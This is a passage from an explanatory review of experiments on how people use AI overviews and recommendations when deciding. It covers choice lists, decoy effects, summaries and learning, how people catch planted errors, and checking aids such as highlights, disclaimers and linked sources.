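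Nobody bought anything in this study, and it didn't measure whether the missing products were better. Leaving out L.L.Bean doesn't hurt a shopper if five other jackets are at least as suitable. The lists may also be less uniform in everyday use, because many chatbots search the web before answering.

### Long lists and decoys

People can ask for a longer list to get past the same five names. Research on *choice overload* suggests that this can backfire, because people with too many options may find it harder to choose or be less happy with what they pick. *Decisions with ChatGPT* reports five studies that suggest otherwise for AI-generated lists. In the first two, people tended to respond positively to 60 recommendations from ChatGPT. In two others, people's reactions to long lists depended on whether a human or an AI had made the recommendations. In the last, people generally preferred ChatGPT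 to a human recommender, particularly when there were many options.

A possible explanation, though only a guess, is that people expect a person to have already narrowed the options, but accept a long list from a machine because they can then ask it to narrow the list. The studies examine how people react to long lists and whom they prefer to get them from. They don't show whether people choose better from 60 options than from five.

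In the *decoy effect*, adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the others makes that other option more popular. A chatbot might protect people from this effect by pointing it out. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research company that began as a unit of the UK government, tested this idea on 3,793 adults in the UK and US, using a chatbot based on Gemini Flash 2.5. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes four groups. The first had no chatbot, the second could open one if they wished, and the third had to send it at least one message before answering. The fourth also had to use the chatbot, but the researchers had told it to encourage reflection and not to give answers.

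People chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a combined print and online subscription for $125. Half of them also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription for $125. Unlike in earlier studies, the decoy didn't make the combined subscription more popular among people without a chatbot, so there was no bias for the chatbot to reduce. The decoy did make the combined subscription more popular among people who had to use the chatbot.

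BIT's own tests of the chatbot suggest why. With only two options, the chatbot sometimes warned that the higher price was there to influence the buyer, which pushed people towards the cheap subscription. When the decoy was present, the chatbot correctly identified it, explained that it pushes people towards the combined subscription, and then recommended that subscription as the most logical choice. Each answer sounds sensible by itself, but a user would see only one of them and so couldn't notice that the advice depended on whether the decoy was offered.

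The same chatbot did much better on three other biases.

| Size of the bias | No chatbot | Had to use the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs: extra share who kept a hotel room after paying more for it | 29 points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias: extra share who switched to a slower-on-average route after one bad trip | 32 points | 10 points |
| Anchoring: change in the median guess after seeing a high random number instead of a low one | 24,000 | 2,000 |

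Two of these tasks had a correct answer. One taxi route made drivers late 11% of the time and the other 15%, and the anchoring question asked how many babies are born in the US each day, which a model can recall. The hotel task is less clear. People could move a club meeting from a hotel to a free and better room in a library. Half had already paid $300 for the hotel, while the other half had paid $30 and still owed $270. Moving would save the second half $270, so some of the 29-point gap may reflect a sensible response to future costs. The chatbot's advice was most useful where the stated facts favoured one option, and least consistent where the choice depended on taste.

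Only 70% of the people who had to use the chatbot finished, compared with 94% of those without one. If the people who quit were the most prone to bias, dropout would have exaggerated the chatbot's benefits, but it is unlikely to account for all of them. Assuming that everyone who finished with the chatbot would also have finished without it, dropout alone could explain the smaller sunk-cost effect only if the bias among those who quit were about 67 points, more than twice the average. For outcome bias, it would have to be about 96 points.

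When BIT took the chatbot away and asked similar questions about gym memberships and cinema tickets, the groups no longer differed significantly. People seem to have followed good advice without learning to do the same reasoning themselves.

### Tools that widen the view

Other researchers have built overviews meant to give people more to consider. People often forget objectives that they recognise as important once someone lists them, so a model that lists possible objectives could help a great deal.

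*Selenite* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a browser extension that uses GPT-4 to give readers an overview of their options. When someone reads about prams, for example, it first lists the criteria that people commonly consider and the products on the page. It then marks which criteria each paragraph discusses. At the end of a page, it points out criteria the reader skipped and suggests two that none of the pages so far have covered. It chooses criteria that relate to what the reader has paid attention to but differ from each other, so that the suggestions don't all concern, say, weight and size.

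To check the tool's lists, the researchers collected criteria by hand from the top five Google results on each of ten topics. The tool found 95% of them. Of the criteria it listed, 80% matched the hand-made list, and most of the rest seemed reasonable. It did worst on birthday presents, where only 57% matched, largely because web pages about presents describe them in words like "fun" and "sweet" that are little help in choosing.

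Twelve people then read two review pages about prams and two about robot vacuum cleaners, once with the tool and once without it. They wrote down the criteria they thought important and why, and could search for more.

| Average per person | With Selenite | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Valid criteria written down | 12.9 | 6.8 |
| Share of the hand-made list found | 73% | 30% |
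| Further searches | 2.0 | 0.3 |

The extra searching is the most encouraging result. People with the tool finished sooner but still looked for more information, which suggests that the overview didn't make them feel they already knew enough. The large gain in criteria is less impressive, because the tool displayed nearly all the criteria on the hand-made list and people could copy them down. Nobody had to choose a pram, so the experiment doesn't show whether knowing more criteria led to better choices. It could lead to worse ones if a list of 22 criteria distracted a parent from the few that matter.

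*ChoiceMates* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) is aimed at people who know little about what they are choosing. Someone who wants a camera, for example, talks to several AI characters, each with its own description, priorities and favourite product. One might be a professional photographer who values image quality and recommends an expensive Canon, while another prefers a cheaper Nikon that is easy to use. The user can question one character or several at once, let them debate, bring in new ones, and save useful criteria and options to a separate panel.

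Twelve people made decisions with ChoiceMates, with ordinary web search, and with a commercial tool in which several AI agents work together. They were more satisfied and confident with ChoiceMates than with web search, and explored about as widely. They explored more widely with ChoiceMates than with the commercial tool and rated their own decisions as better, which the paper's abstract reports as "higher decision quality". The characters in ChoiceMates have no experience of using a camera, so their disagreements can show what people tend to care about but are not evidence of how the cameras perform.

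Decision analysts, who help organisations work through difficult choices, have studied for decades how to get people to think of more objectives and options. *Assessing the Quality of Large Language Models and Human Inputs to a Decision* proposes a framework for comparing what models and people contribute, and applies it to two benchmark cases. Such comparisons matter because a model could list many plausible objectives that the decision-maker doesn't share, and someone who only counted the objectives would score them all as successes.

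### What readers learn from a summary

The overviews of the benefits of raw milk and fluoride suggest that people's preferences are easier to sway when they know little about a subject, so it matters how much they learn from an overview. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran seven experiments on this question, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*.

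In the first experiment, 1,104 people learned how to plant a vegetable garden from either Google search or ChatGPT, then wrote advice for a friend. In a second, 1,979 people each typed one query and received the same prepared information, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary, so that only the form of the answer differed. In a third, people used either ordinary Google results or Google's AI Overview to learn about leading a healthier life.

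People who read summaries spent less time learning, said they had learned fewer new things, and put less thought into their advice. Their advice was shorter, contained less original content, and was more similar from person to person. Recipients were less likely to take it. The differences remained even when the summaries came with live web links.

The second experiment makes it unlikely that ChatGPT simply provided worse information. Melumad and Yun's explanation is that people learn by finding and combining sources, and a summary does that work for them. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* cites a separate experiment with a similar result. People who did research with ChatGPT reported less mental effort than people who used a search engine, but they also engaged with the material less deeply.

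These results don't show that people who read summaries make worse choices. Short, unoriginal advice about planting tomatoes may be good advice, and saving time is one of the main reasons to use a summary. The participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, so people with more at stake might have read further. Still, someone with only a shallow understanding of heating systems may struggle when the installer asks a question the overview didn't cover.

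Summaries can improve learning when people read them as well as the source. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of eye-tracking research, describes an experiment in which people learned from videos. Those who also received a generated summary or mind map did better on a test immediately afterwards than those who had only the video. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, by contrast, the summary mostly replaced the sources. An overview may therefore affect people quite differently if they go on to open a few pages than if they read only the overview.

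### When a changed preference is a worse decision

A person who changes their mind after reading an overview may have been misled or learned something. As with the three flats, scoring the choice by the person's original weights can't show which happened. For example, first-time parents may learn from an overview to check whether a pram fits in the car.

Comparing groups can reveal a problem even when nobody knows the right way to weigh the evidence. If two overviews of the same material push people in opposite directions, at least one group has moved for a reason other than the evidence. Readers of the benefit and harm overviews ended up 0.77 points apart. The experiment doesn't show which group was closer to a sensible view, and the answer may differ between raw milk and fluoride. It also can't show that an overview everyone reads is free of slant, because a slant that moves all readers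 in the same direction leaves no gap between them.

The same logic applies to the decoy experiment, which uses a list of options. A magazine's bad print-only deal doesn't affect how much someone would enjoy the online edition. If advice makes people's choices depend on that deal, it has made them less consistent, whichever subscription they ought to buy.

For an individual, a better test is whether the person keeps the new preference after seeing what the overview left out. A parent who starts to care about the size of a folded pram would probably still care after reading ten full reviews. Someone who starts to favour raw milk after an overview of its benefits might change their mind again on reading about infections, in which case the overview led them away from their own goal of staying healthy. Researchers could test this by giving people the full sources after they have chosen and letting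 them switch. Some people would keep their first choice out of pride or habit, so the number who switch would probably understate how many were misled.

Another possibility is to wait until people have used the product. Someone who has pushed a pram for six months knows much better what matters in one, so their weights then would be a fairer standard than their weights before reading anything. But using a product changes people's preferences too, and owners can grow fond of a poor one. They also rarely get to try the prams that weren't on the list.

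## Experiments with errors planted in the overview

In the car experiment, GPT-3.5 happened to give only 27 people a wrong number, so only they could have caught one. Planting errors gives more reliable estimates of how often people catch them. Researchers take a correct answer, introduce one error, check that the rest is still correct, and show it to many people, along with correct answers for comparison.

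A person can respond to a planted error by rejecting the whole answer, asking for a change to the faulty part, or stating what is wrong. Only the last shows that the person found the error. For example, someone might turn down a hotel because they dislike the street, without noticing that the hotel is over budget.

### Earbuds that block out the traffic

Zheng and colleagues first ran a pilot with 21 people, each of whom saw one correct answer, one with a factual error and one with a constraint violation. Six people found the constraint violation and one found the factual error. People could catch the violation by rereading the request, without checking the sources. The gap could be due to chance with so few people, but the researchers worried that almost nobody would find factual errors in a larger study either, so they planted only constraint violations in the main study. Their main results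 therefore concern the kind of error that people probably find more easily.

In the main study, each of the 180 participants made three of six decisions: buying earbuds, fitting a smart lock, spending a weekend in New York, renting a flat in Chicago, buying a car and arranging a group dinner. A brief listing the requirements stayed on the screen. For example, the earbuds were for cycling, so they had to let in outside sound. The seller had to take back opened earbuds for at least 30 days, and the charger had to use USB-C. The assistant's answer was about 200 words long, with one paragraph for each of these three requirements.

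Each person saw three answers, two of which each broke one requirement. One answer recommended earbuds and mentioned that they block traffic noise. Another recommended a flat at $1,490 a month plus $105 for heat and hot water, when the limit for the total was $1,550. Every paragraph reported its source accurately. The researchers had prepared all the text in advance, so the results don't depend on any particular model's accuracy.

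Half the participants received the answer straight away, with options that the software had picked at random. The assistant first asked the other half about their preferences in two of the three parts, such as whether they would rather wait for free delivery or pay more to have the earbuds that day, and its answer followed those preferences.

| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
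| Time deciding and writing any request | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

All four differences are statistically significant. People who had answered questions also felt less need to double-check. They opened at least one source for 37% of answers, compared with 46% in the other group, but that difference could be due to chance.

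Without questions, people accepted 39% of the flawed answers unchanged and named the violation in 38%. In the remaining 23%, they asked for a change without mentioning the violation, often because they wanted a different option or more information. People left the faulty paragraph alone in 57% of cases, either because they accepted the whole answer or because they asked for changes only to other paragraphs.

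Where the error was made a large difference among people who had answered questions.

| | No questions | Questions, error in the part not asked about | Questions, error in a part asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole answer unchanged | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| Kept the faulty paragraph | 57% | 59% | 72% |
| Named the violation | 38% | 37% | 23% |

People who were asked questions caught errors in the part that the questions didn't cover about as often as people who were asked none (first two columns). Nearly all the extra acceptance of errors was in the parts that the questions did cover, even though the questions were about preferences and never about the requirements themselves. For example, someone who had just told the assistant that they didn't want to drop an earbud in the road would read about a pair with hooks that hold them in place, in the same paragraph that said the earbuds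 shut out traffic.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may treat a topic as settled once they have discussed it, or may skim a paragraph because it visibly gives them what they asked for. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because everyone who answered a question also got a paragraph that fit their answer. Researchers could distinguish them by testing an assistant that asked the questions but ignored the replies, or one that had people's preferences already, without asking.

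### Whether the questions did harm

The questions raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 points and of flawed answers by 13. In signal detection terms, they mainly shifted people's criterion, making them more willing to accept any answer, and hardly changed their sensitivity, or how well they told correct answers from flawed ones. Whether that is bad depends on how often answers are wrong and how much harm a missed error does.

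Some of the extra acceptance was clearly good. When the assistant asked no questions first, people requested a different option for reasons of taste after 19% of answers. When it did ask questions first, this fell to 11%, because the assistant had already given them what they preferred.

If one answer in ten were flawed and people behaved as they did in the experiment, asking questions first would spare them from revising 135 of the 900 correct answers in every 1,000. It would also leave nine more errors in place among the 100 flawed answers, since the share of faulty paragraphs that people kept rose from 57% to 66%. The questions would then do more good than harm unless missing an error was more than 15 times worse than revising a correct answer. Missing a restaurant's booking fee probably wouldn't be that bad, but signing for a flat that demands two months' rent as a deposit, when the renter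 can afford only one, easily could be.

Two out of three answers in the experiment were flawed, a far higher error rate than a usable assistant would have. At that rate, the questions would do harm once a missed error was nearly as bad as a revision.

The rise from 57% to 66% was not statistically significant, and neither was the fall in how often people named the violation, from 38% to 30%. The evidence that questions made people accept more answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that they made people miss more errors, except in the parts the questions covered. In real use, an assistant that asks questions first may also make fewer mistakes, but the experiment couldn't show that because the researchers had fixed the number of mistakes in advance.

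### Suspecting an error and acting on it

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research relevant to AI advisers provided by organisations, such as a shop's chatbot or an employer's help tool. They distinguish verification, reliance and *scepticism*, which studies tend to treat as one thing. Scepticism means recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. A sceptical reader may not verify an answer, and a person who tries to verify it may still miss an error.

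They classify all 18 studies in their table as examining reliance, but only six as examining verification and two as examining scepticism. None examines all three. If people in such a study accept fewer wrong answers after a change to the system, the researchers usually can't tell whether the people became more suspicious, checked more, or got better at checking.

At the end of the session, Zheng and colleagues collected some of the missing evidence by explaining each planted violation to the participants who had seen it and asking whether they had noticed it.

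| What people said afterwards | Number of flawed answers | Kept the faulty paragraph | Had named the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| They noticed this violation | 162 | 24% | 72% |
| They suspected that something was wrong | 84 | 90% | 1% |
| They noticed nothing | 114 | 92% | 4% |

People who merely suspected a problem kept the faulty paragraph almost as often as people who noticed nothing, so on these figures suspicion helped little unless it led someone to the sentence that was wrong. Some people kept a paragraph that they said they knew was faulty. They may have thought that the requirement didn't matter much, or they may not have noticed the violation until the researchers explained it. People can easily claim afterwards that they saw a mistake, so the first row probably includes some who didn't.

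Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. Warning people in advance about AI as a source of information lowered their general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific false statements it generated.

Blanchard and colleagues also describe two ways readers can become sceptical. They may notice something odd in the answer, such as two numbers that don't fit together, or they may know that a certain kind of content is often wrong and so check, say, return policies more carefully than colours. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared different kinds of content within one experiment, so it is unclear whether people check some kinds more carefully than others. Researchers could test this by planting an error in a vacuum cleaner's price for some people and in its noise level for others, then comparing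 how many people find each error.

### Doctors and drafted replies

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors review drafted replies to patients. Doctors know the subject and are responsible for what they send. Twenty primary care physicians worked through 18 patient messages, each with a reply supposedly drafted by an AI. Four of the drafts contained a planted factual error or a harmful omission.

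The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts without edits, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts on average. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one flawed reply.

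Physicians missed about 67% of the errors but sent only about 40% of the flawed drafts unedited, so in roughly a quarter of cases they edited the draft and still left the error in. Shoppers in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues similarly changed one paragraph and kept the faulty one. An edit is therefore poor evidence that someone has checked the text, and a hospital that counted edits to see whether its doctors were reviewing drafts would overestimate how well they did so.

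The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. These figures come from *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which collected published figures on how well people find omissions to compare them with automatic checkers. The result is surprising, given how poorly people noticed the missing branches of a fault tree. One possible reason is that a doctor already knows what a reply about chest pain should include and can check the draft against that, whereas a renter doesn't know which flats are on the market. The comparison between omissions and factual errors also rests on only four drafts, so one easily spotted omission could have hidden a real difference.

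Other studies that Fox and colleagues cite found higher detection rates on easier tasks. Clinicians who read a text with its source next to it found 50.4% of the omissions. When words were missing from a report and the gap was evident from the report itself, twelve radiologists found 61.8% of the omissions on average, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. Fox and colleagues found no figures for how often people notice an omission that the same text partly makes up for elsewhere. For example, a comparison of printers might leave an ink subscription out of the price column but mention it three paragraphs later.

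Natural errors in such drafts are less common than the four in 18 that Biro and colleagues planted. Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, reported in 2024 that 7% of the replies GPT-4 drafted would have been unsafe to send unedited. If physicians sent every draft and missed two thirds of the unsafe ones, about 47 in every 1,000 replies sent to patients would be unsafe. GPT-4 is now old, and a current model might produce fewer unsafe drafts, but physicians who see fewer might also check less.

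Doctors may use drafts more cautiously at work than in a simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them. This would keep many errors from reaching patients, mainly because most drafts were never sent, but it doesn't show that clinicians found the errors in the drafts they used.

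### Who catches them

The wide range among the radiologists suggests that some people are much better at spotting errors than others, but few studies have looked at who these people are. The largest relevant study measured how people use an AI's advice, not whether they spot its errors. Mei, Pang and colleagues (*Passing the Buck to AI*, 2025) asked 810 volunteers from 69 countries to judge whether ten statements about food were facts or myths, such as the claim that pregnant women should eat for two. For each statement, the volunteers could look at a verdict from ChatGPT and then at a short explanation. The verdict was wrong for four of the ten statements, mostly because the researchers had reversed it.

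The volunteers also filled in a questionnaire on how they make decisions. It measured *vigilance*, the habit of searching for information thoroughly before choosing, and *buckpassing*, the tendency to leave decisions to someone else.

People who scored high on buckpassing looked at the AI's verdict for 33% of statements, compared with 25% for those who scored low. High scorers also spent less time on the explanations, and 20% of them said they had relied on the AI most or all of the time, compared with 12% of low scorers. More vigilant people spent longer on the explanations. These effects are small. Each extra point on the 12-point vigilance scale went with about half a second more reading, compared with an average reading time of 14 seconds. The link between buckpassing and looking at verdicts was no longer quite significant once Mei and colleagues controlled for age, education and similar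 factors.

Decision style made no significant difference to how many statements people judged correctly. Mei and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy. The test was also weak because people looked at the verdict for only 30% of statements. Four of the ten verdicts were wrong, so each person saw about 1.2 wrong verdicts on average, and the most frequent buckpassers would have seen only about 0.3 more than the least frequent. Even if buckpassers believed every verdict they read, their scores would have been only slightly lower.

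People who rated their knowledge of nutrition as below average looked at more verdicts than those who rated it above average, and spent about four seconds longer on each explanation they opened.

People's behaviour during a task may reveal more than a questionnaire about their habits. In an experiment summarised by Blanchard and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted plausible false information in a model's responses while 77 people solved a quiz, summarised an article or planned a trip. The people who relied on the model most copied whole paragraphs, went back to it repeatedly and didn't read the task properly at the start. Some hesitated over a false statement but accepted it anyway. Those who relied on the model least read the task closely first. These observations don't explain why some people work more carefully than others, but software could record such behaviour without having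 to question people.

Asking people whether they check is less useful. Of the 180 participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, 143 said they always or often compare options and check details themselves when they use AI in daily life. Yet participants overall kept the faulty paragraph about 61% of the time. Even if the other 37 had kept it every time, the 143 who said they always or often check would still have kept it about half the time.

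Blanchard and colleagues note two other groups who might miss more errors. In a survey of office workers, those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability to do the task reported more. People who know less about how AI works tend to be more open to using it. Neither finding shows that these people miss more errors, which would have to be tested in an experiment with planted errors.

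### How planted errors differ from real ones

Errors were more common in these experiments than in Google's overviews. Zheng and colleagues planted errors in two thirds of the answers in their main experiment, and errors appeared in four of the ten verdicts on food and four of the 18 drafts for doctors. Google's overviews were wrong 9% of the time, even on questions chosen for their difficulty. People therefore probably catch a smaller share of errors at home than in these experiments.

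Planted errors are also clearer and more isolated than real ones, because researchers need to be certain that an answer contains exactly one error. Zheng and colleagues had two people check all 72 paragraphs for this. A real overview may contain a claim that is true of last year's model, or a condition that applies only to some buyers, and a reader could read it closely without being able to tell that it is false. But a real answer with one error often has several, and a reader who spots one may start to doubt the rest.

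Other features of the experiments could bias the results in either direction. Zheng and colleagues told participants to evaluate each answer against the requirements, which no shopping assistant does. But the requirements were somebody else's, and participants had read them in a brief only a minute earlier, whereas people who cycle to work every day would probably remember that they need to hear the traffic. Participants could also earn a 20 pence bonus for careful answers and would lose nothing if the lock arrived late.

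A more realistic experiment would recruit people who are about to buy something, record their own requirements, plant errors at a realistic rate and correct them before anyone pays. It would also be expensive, because the rarer the errors are, the more answers the experiment needs. Zheng and colleagues needed 540 answers to observe how people handled 360 flawed ones. If only one answer in 20 had been flawed, they would have needed 7,200.

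## Experiments on tools that help people check

In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who only suspected that something was wrong kept the faulty paragraph almost as often as people who noticed nothing. A checking tool therefore has to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, not just make them suspicious.

A rough way to measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones is to subtract the share of wrong answers they follow from the share of right answers they follow. Someone who follows 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones has a gap of 50 points. If a tool lowers both shares by the same amount, the gap doesn't change, and people have only become more cautious.

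### Highlighting doubtful figures

After nobody caught GPT-3.5's mistake in the car experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tried using colour to warn people in a second experiment. In it, 120 people used a tool built on GPT-3 to compare three pairs of SUVs, again on cargo space relative to length.

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text and then picking a piece. The researchers treated this probability as a measure of the model's confidence in each measurement. For one group, the tool marked a measurement in red if its probability was 50% or less and in green if it was higher. Another group saw only the red marks, and a control group saw plain text. The researchers used GPT-3, which was already outdated, because OpenAI didn't provide these probabilities for GPT-3.5.

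The first two pairs were easy for the model. On the third, its first answer often contained a mistake.

| | Plain text | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choices, third pair | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Queries, third pair | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Rated reliability, out of 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Rated experience, out of 5 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

Highlights doubled the share of right choices, mostly by prompting people to ask again. Among people with highlights who began by asking for the whole comparison in one query, 5 out of 24 followed up on the second pair, where the answer was right, and 15 out of 31 followed up on the third. People with highlights also spent longer on the third pair. The differences in ratings could be due to chance.

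Accuracy on the easy pairs was high in all three groups, so the highlights don't seem to have led people to reject right answers. But the researchers had arranged for the model's confidence to be high when its answers were right and low when they were wrong. They gave it the true measurements in advance for everything except the first query about the third pair, so anyone who asked again would usually get the correct number.

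A real tool may repeat its mistake without marking it red. The probability measures how predictable a piece of text is, so a model trained on many web pages with the same wrong figure can give that figure a high probability. Spatharioti and colleagues warn that these probabilities don't always match how often a model is right, and that training a model on people's preferences can make the match worse. If half of the wrong figures had no red mark, and people treated those as the control group did, right choices on hard pairs would fall from 53% to about 40%. Green marks could lower that further, because they would present the wrong figures with the highest probabilities as reliable.

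### Disclaimers, highlights and withheld answers

Highlights were less useful when people could not ask the AI again. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question on their own, read advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

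One group saw the plain advice. A second group's advice ended with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third group's advice had colours marking the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. A fourth group read an argument that did not state the answer it supported, so they had to work out the answer themselves. For the jars, this meant doing the last step of the calculation.

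The researchers looked only at cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice. On the logic questions, these were the results:

| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlights | Answer withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Gap | 10 points | 27 points | 14 points | 21 points |

Highlights mainly made people more cautious about following advice. People followed less wrong advice, but they also seem to have followed less right advice, although that second drop was not statistically significant. If we take these figures at face value and count rejecting right advice as just as bad as following wrong advice, highlights did more good than harm only if at least 44% of the advice that people initially disagreed with was wrong. Few people would use an assistant that was wrong that often when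 they disagreed with it.

The colours may also have been hard to use. In the car experiment, a red mark showed people a specific number they could ask about again. Here the colours marked words in an argument, and a model's choice of the next word can be uncertain even when its conclusion is not. People who saw highlights rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, and took longer to read it.

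Withholding the answer significantly reduced how often people followed wrong advice on the logic questions. With the jars, it led many people to ignore the advice. When the advice was better than their own estimate, only 67% moved towards it, compared with 91% of those who saw plain advice. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate.

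The disclaimer produced the largest gap and took almost no extra time. This is surprising, since adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect in Skitka's flight simulator. But the evidence for the disclaimer is weak. Bo and colleagues tested three aids on several measures without correcting for the number of tests, and the improvement was barely significant (p = 0.04) and didn't appear with the jars. Each person also saw the disclaimer only four times, and the researchers expect people to stop noticing it with longer use.

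None of the aids significantly changed how many logic questions people got right. Across all groups, accuracy rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after it. It would have reached 62% if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice. On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more when they chose wrongly between the two than when they chose correctly.

### Making people think first

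Everyone in that experiment had to answer before seeing the advice, which may have made them more careful. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea. They borrowed it from medicine, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis are meant to interrupt quick, habitual judgments.

In one experiment, 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in each meal and replace it with something similar in flavour but low in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and showed how each would change the carbohydrates and flavour. It identified the right ingredient in three quarters of the meals.

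Some people saw the suggestions immediately. Others had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. All three of these designs were meant to make people think first. The researchers analysed them as a group, then compared them with each other and found no significant differences.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|
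| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient, AI right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Thinking first more than tripled the share of right choices when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. It made no difference to overall accuracy, apparently because the gain of 19 points on these meals was nearly cancelled by a loss on the three quarters of meals where the AI was right. People seem to have lost about 5 points there, as shown in the third row, which follows from the other figures. If the AI had been right on 90% of meals and people had behaved the same way, thinking first would have lowered their overall accuracy from about 66% to 63%.

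The paper's abstract reports a trade-off between how well a design worked and how much people liked it. People did rate the thinking-first designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5) than showing suggestions immediately (2.64). They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system, but neither difference was significant. Participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong.

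Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that thinking first helped people more if they enjoy mental effort. The difference was clearest for complete answers, which had to include both the right ingredient and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, the share of complete answers that were correct rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy mental effort and from 3% to 6% among the others. For the ingredient alone, the two groups improved by similar amounts, 21 and 17 percentage points, so the conclusion depends on the measure used.

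A shopping assistant could ask people to name their own favourite before it shows its list, which would at least give them something to compare with the recommendation. The choice of question probably matters, because clarifying questions about preferences led people in Zheng and colleagues' experiment to accept more answers.

### Sources and explanations

Most overviews come with two possible aids to checking, an explanation and some links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of each. They asked 308 people eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI assistant answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanatory paragraph written by GPT-4o, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

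| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right answers | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Followed wrong answers | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
| Gap | −11 points | −5 points | 5 points | 3 points |
| Time, right answers | 63 seconds | 65 seconds | 74 seconds | 78 seconds |
| Time, wrong answers | 53 seconds | 63 seconds | 83 seconds | 86 seconds |

People who saw only Theta's answer followed it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong without help. On these questions, Theta's wrong answers sounded more plausible than its right ones. The differences between columns are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

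Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. Sources made them follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones. When answers came with both explanations and sources, people followed wrong ones almost as often as when they came with neither. Adding sources to an explanation, which is all a chatbot without search provides, reduced the share of wrong answers people followed from 83% to 77%.

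Which version is best depends on how often the AI is right, and explanations are more useful when it usually is. In the experiment, people chose the right answer most often when they saw sources but no explanation. If Theta had been right nine times out of ten, and people had followed its right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, they would have reached the right answer 63% of the time with the answer only, 69% with sources, 72% with an explanation and 74% with both.

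People clicked on a link for only about a quarter of the answers that had any, and 189 of the 308 never clicked. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them and 20% when there were no links. More careful people probably click more, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Sources may also have had some effect on people who didn't open them. Most people who opened a source still got the wrong answer, although the linked pages were relevant and mostly accurate.

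Links also made people more confident in their final answers, including when Theta was wrong. Some participants wrote that having links made an answer more credible, so links can reassure people who never open them.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which gave people a useful warning. The one about Brazil answered "yes" but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People followed wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. The contradictions weren't planted at random, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap. Still, 70% is high for a mistake that simple arithmetic would expose. A tool that pointed out contradictions might help, and it could do so without opening any sources.

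### Full text, passages or a justification

Since so few people open links, an assistant could instead put the evidence next to each claim. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared three ways of doing this. Their 162 participants checked a table of facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the entries were wrong. For example, one listed a study's location as Alberta, but according to the article it was in Scotland.

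One group could open the full article. A second saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the entry. A third saw a justification by GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model the researchers had told to explain why the entry was appropriate.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Generated justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Judgments that were correct | 86% | 83% | 81% |
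| Right entries accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
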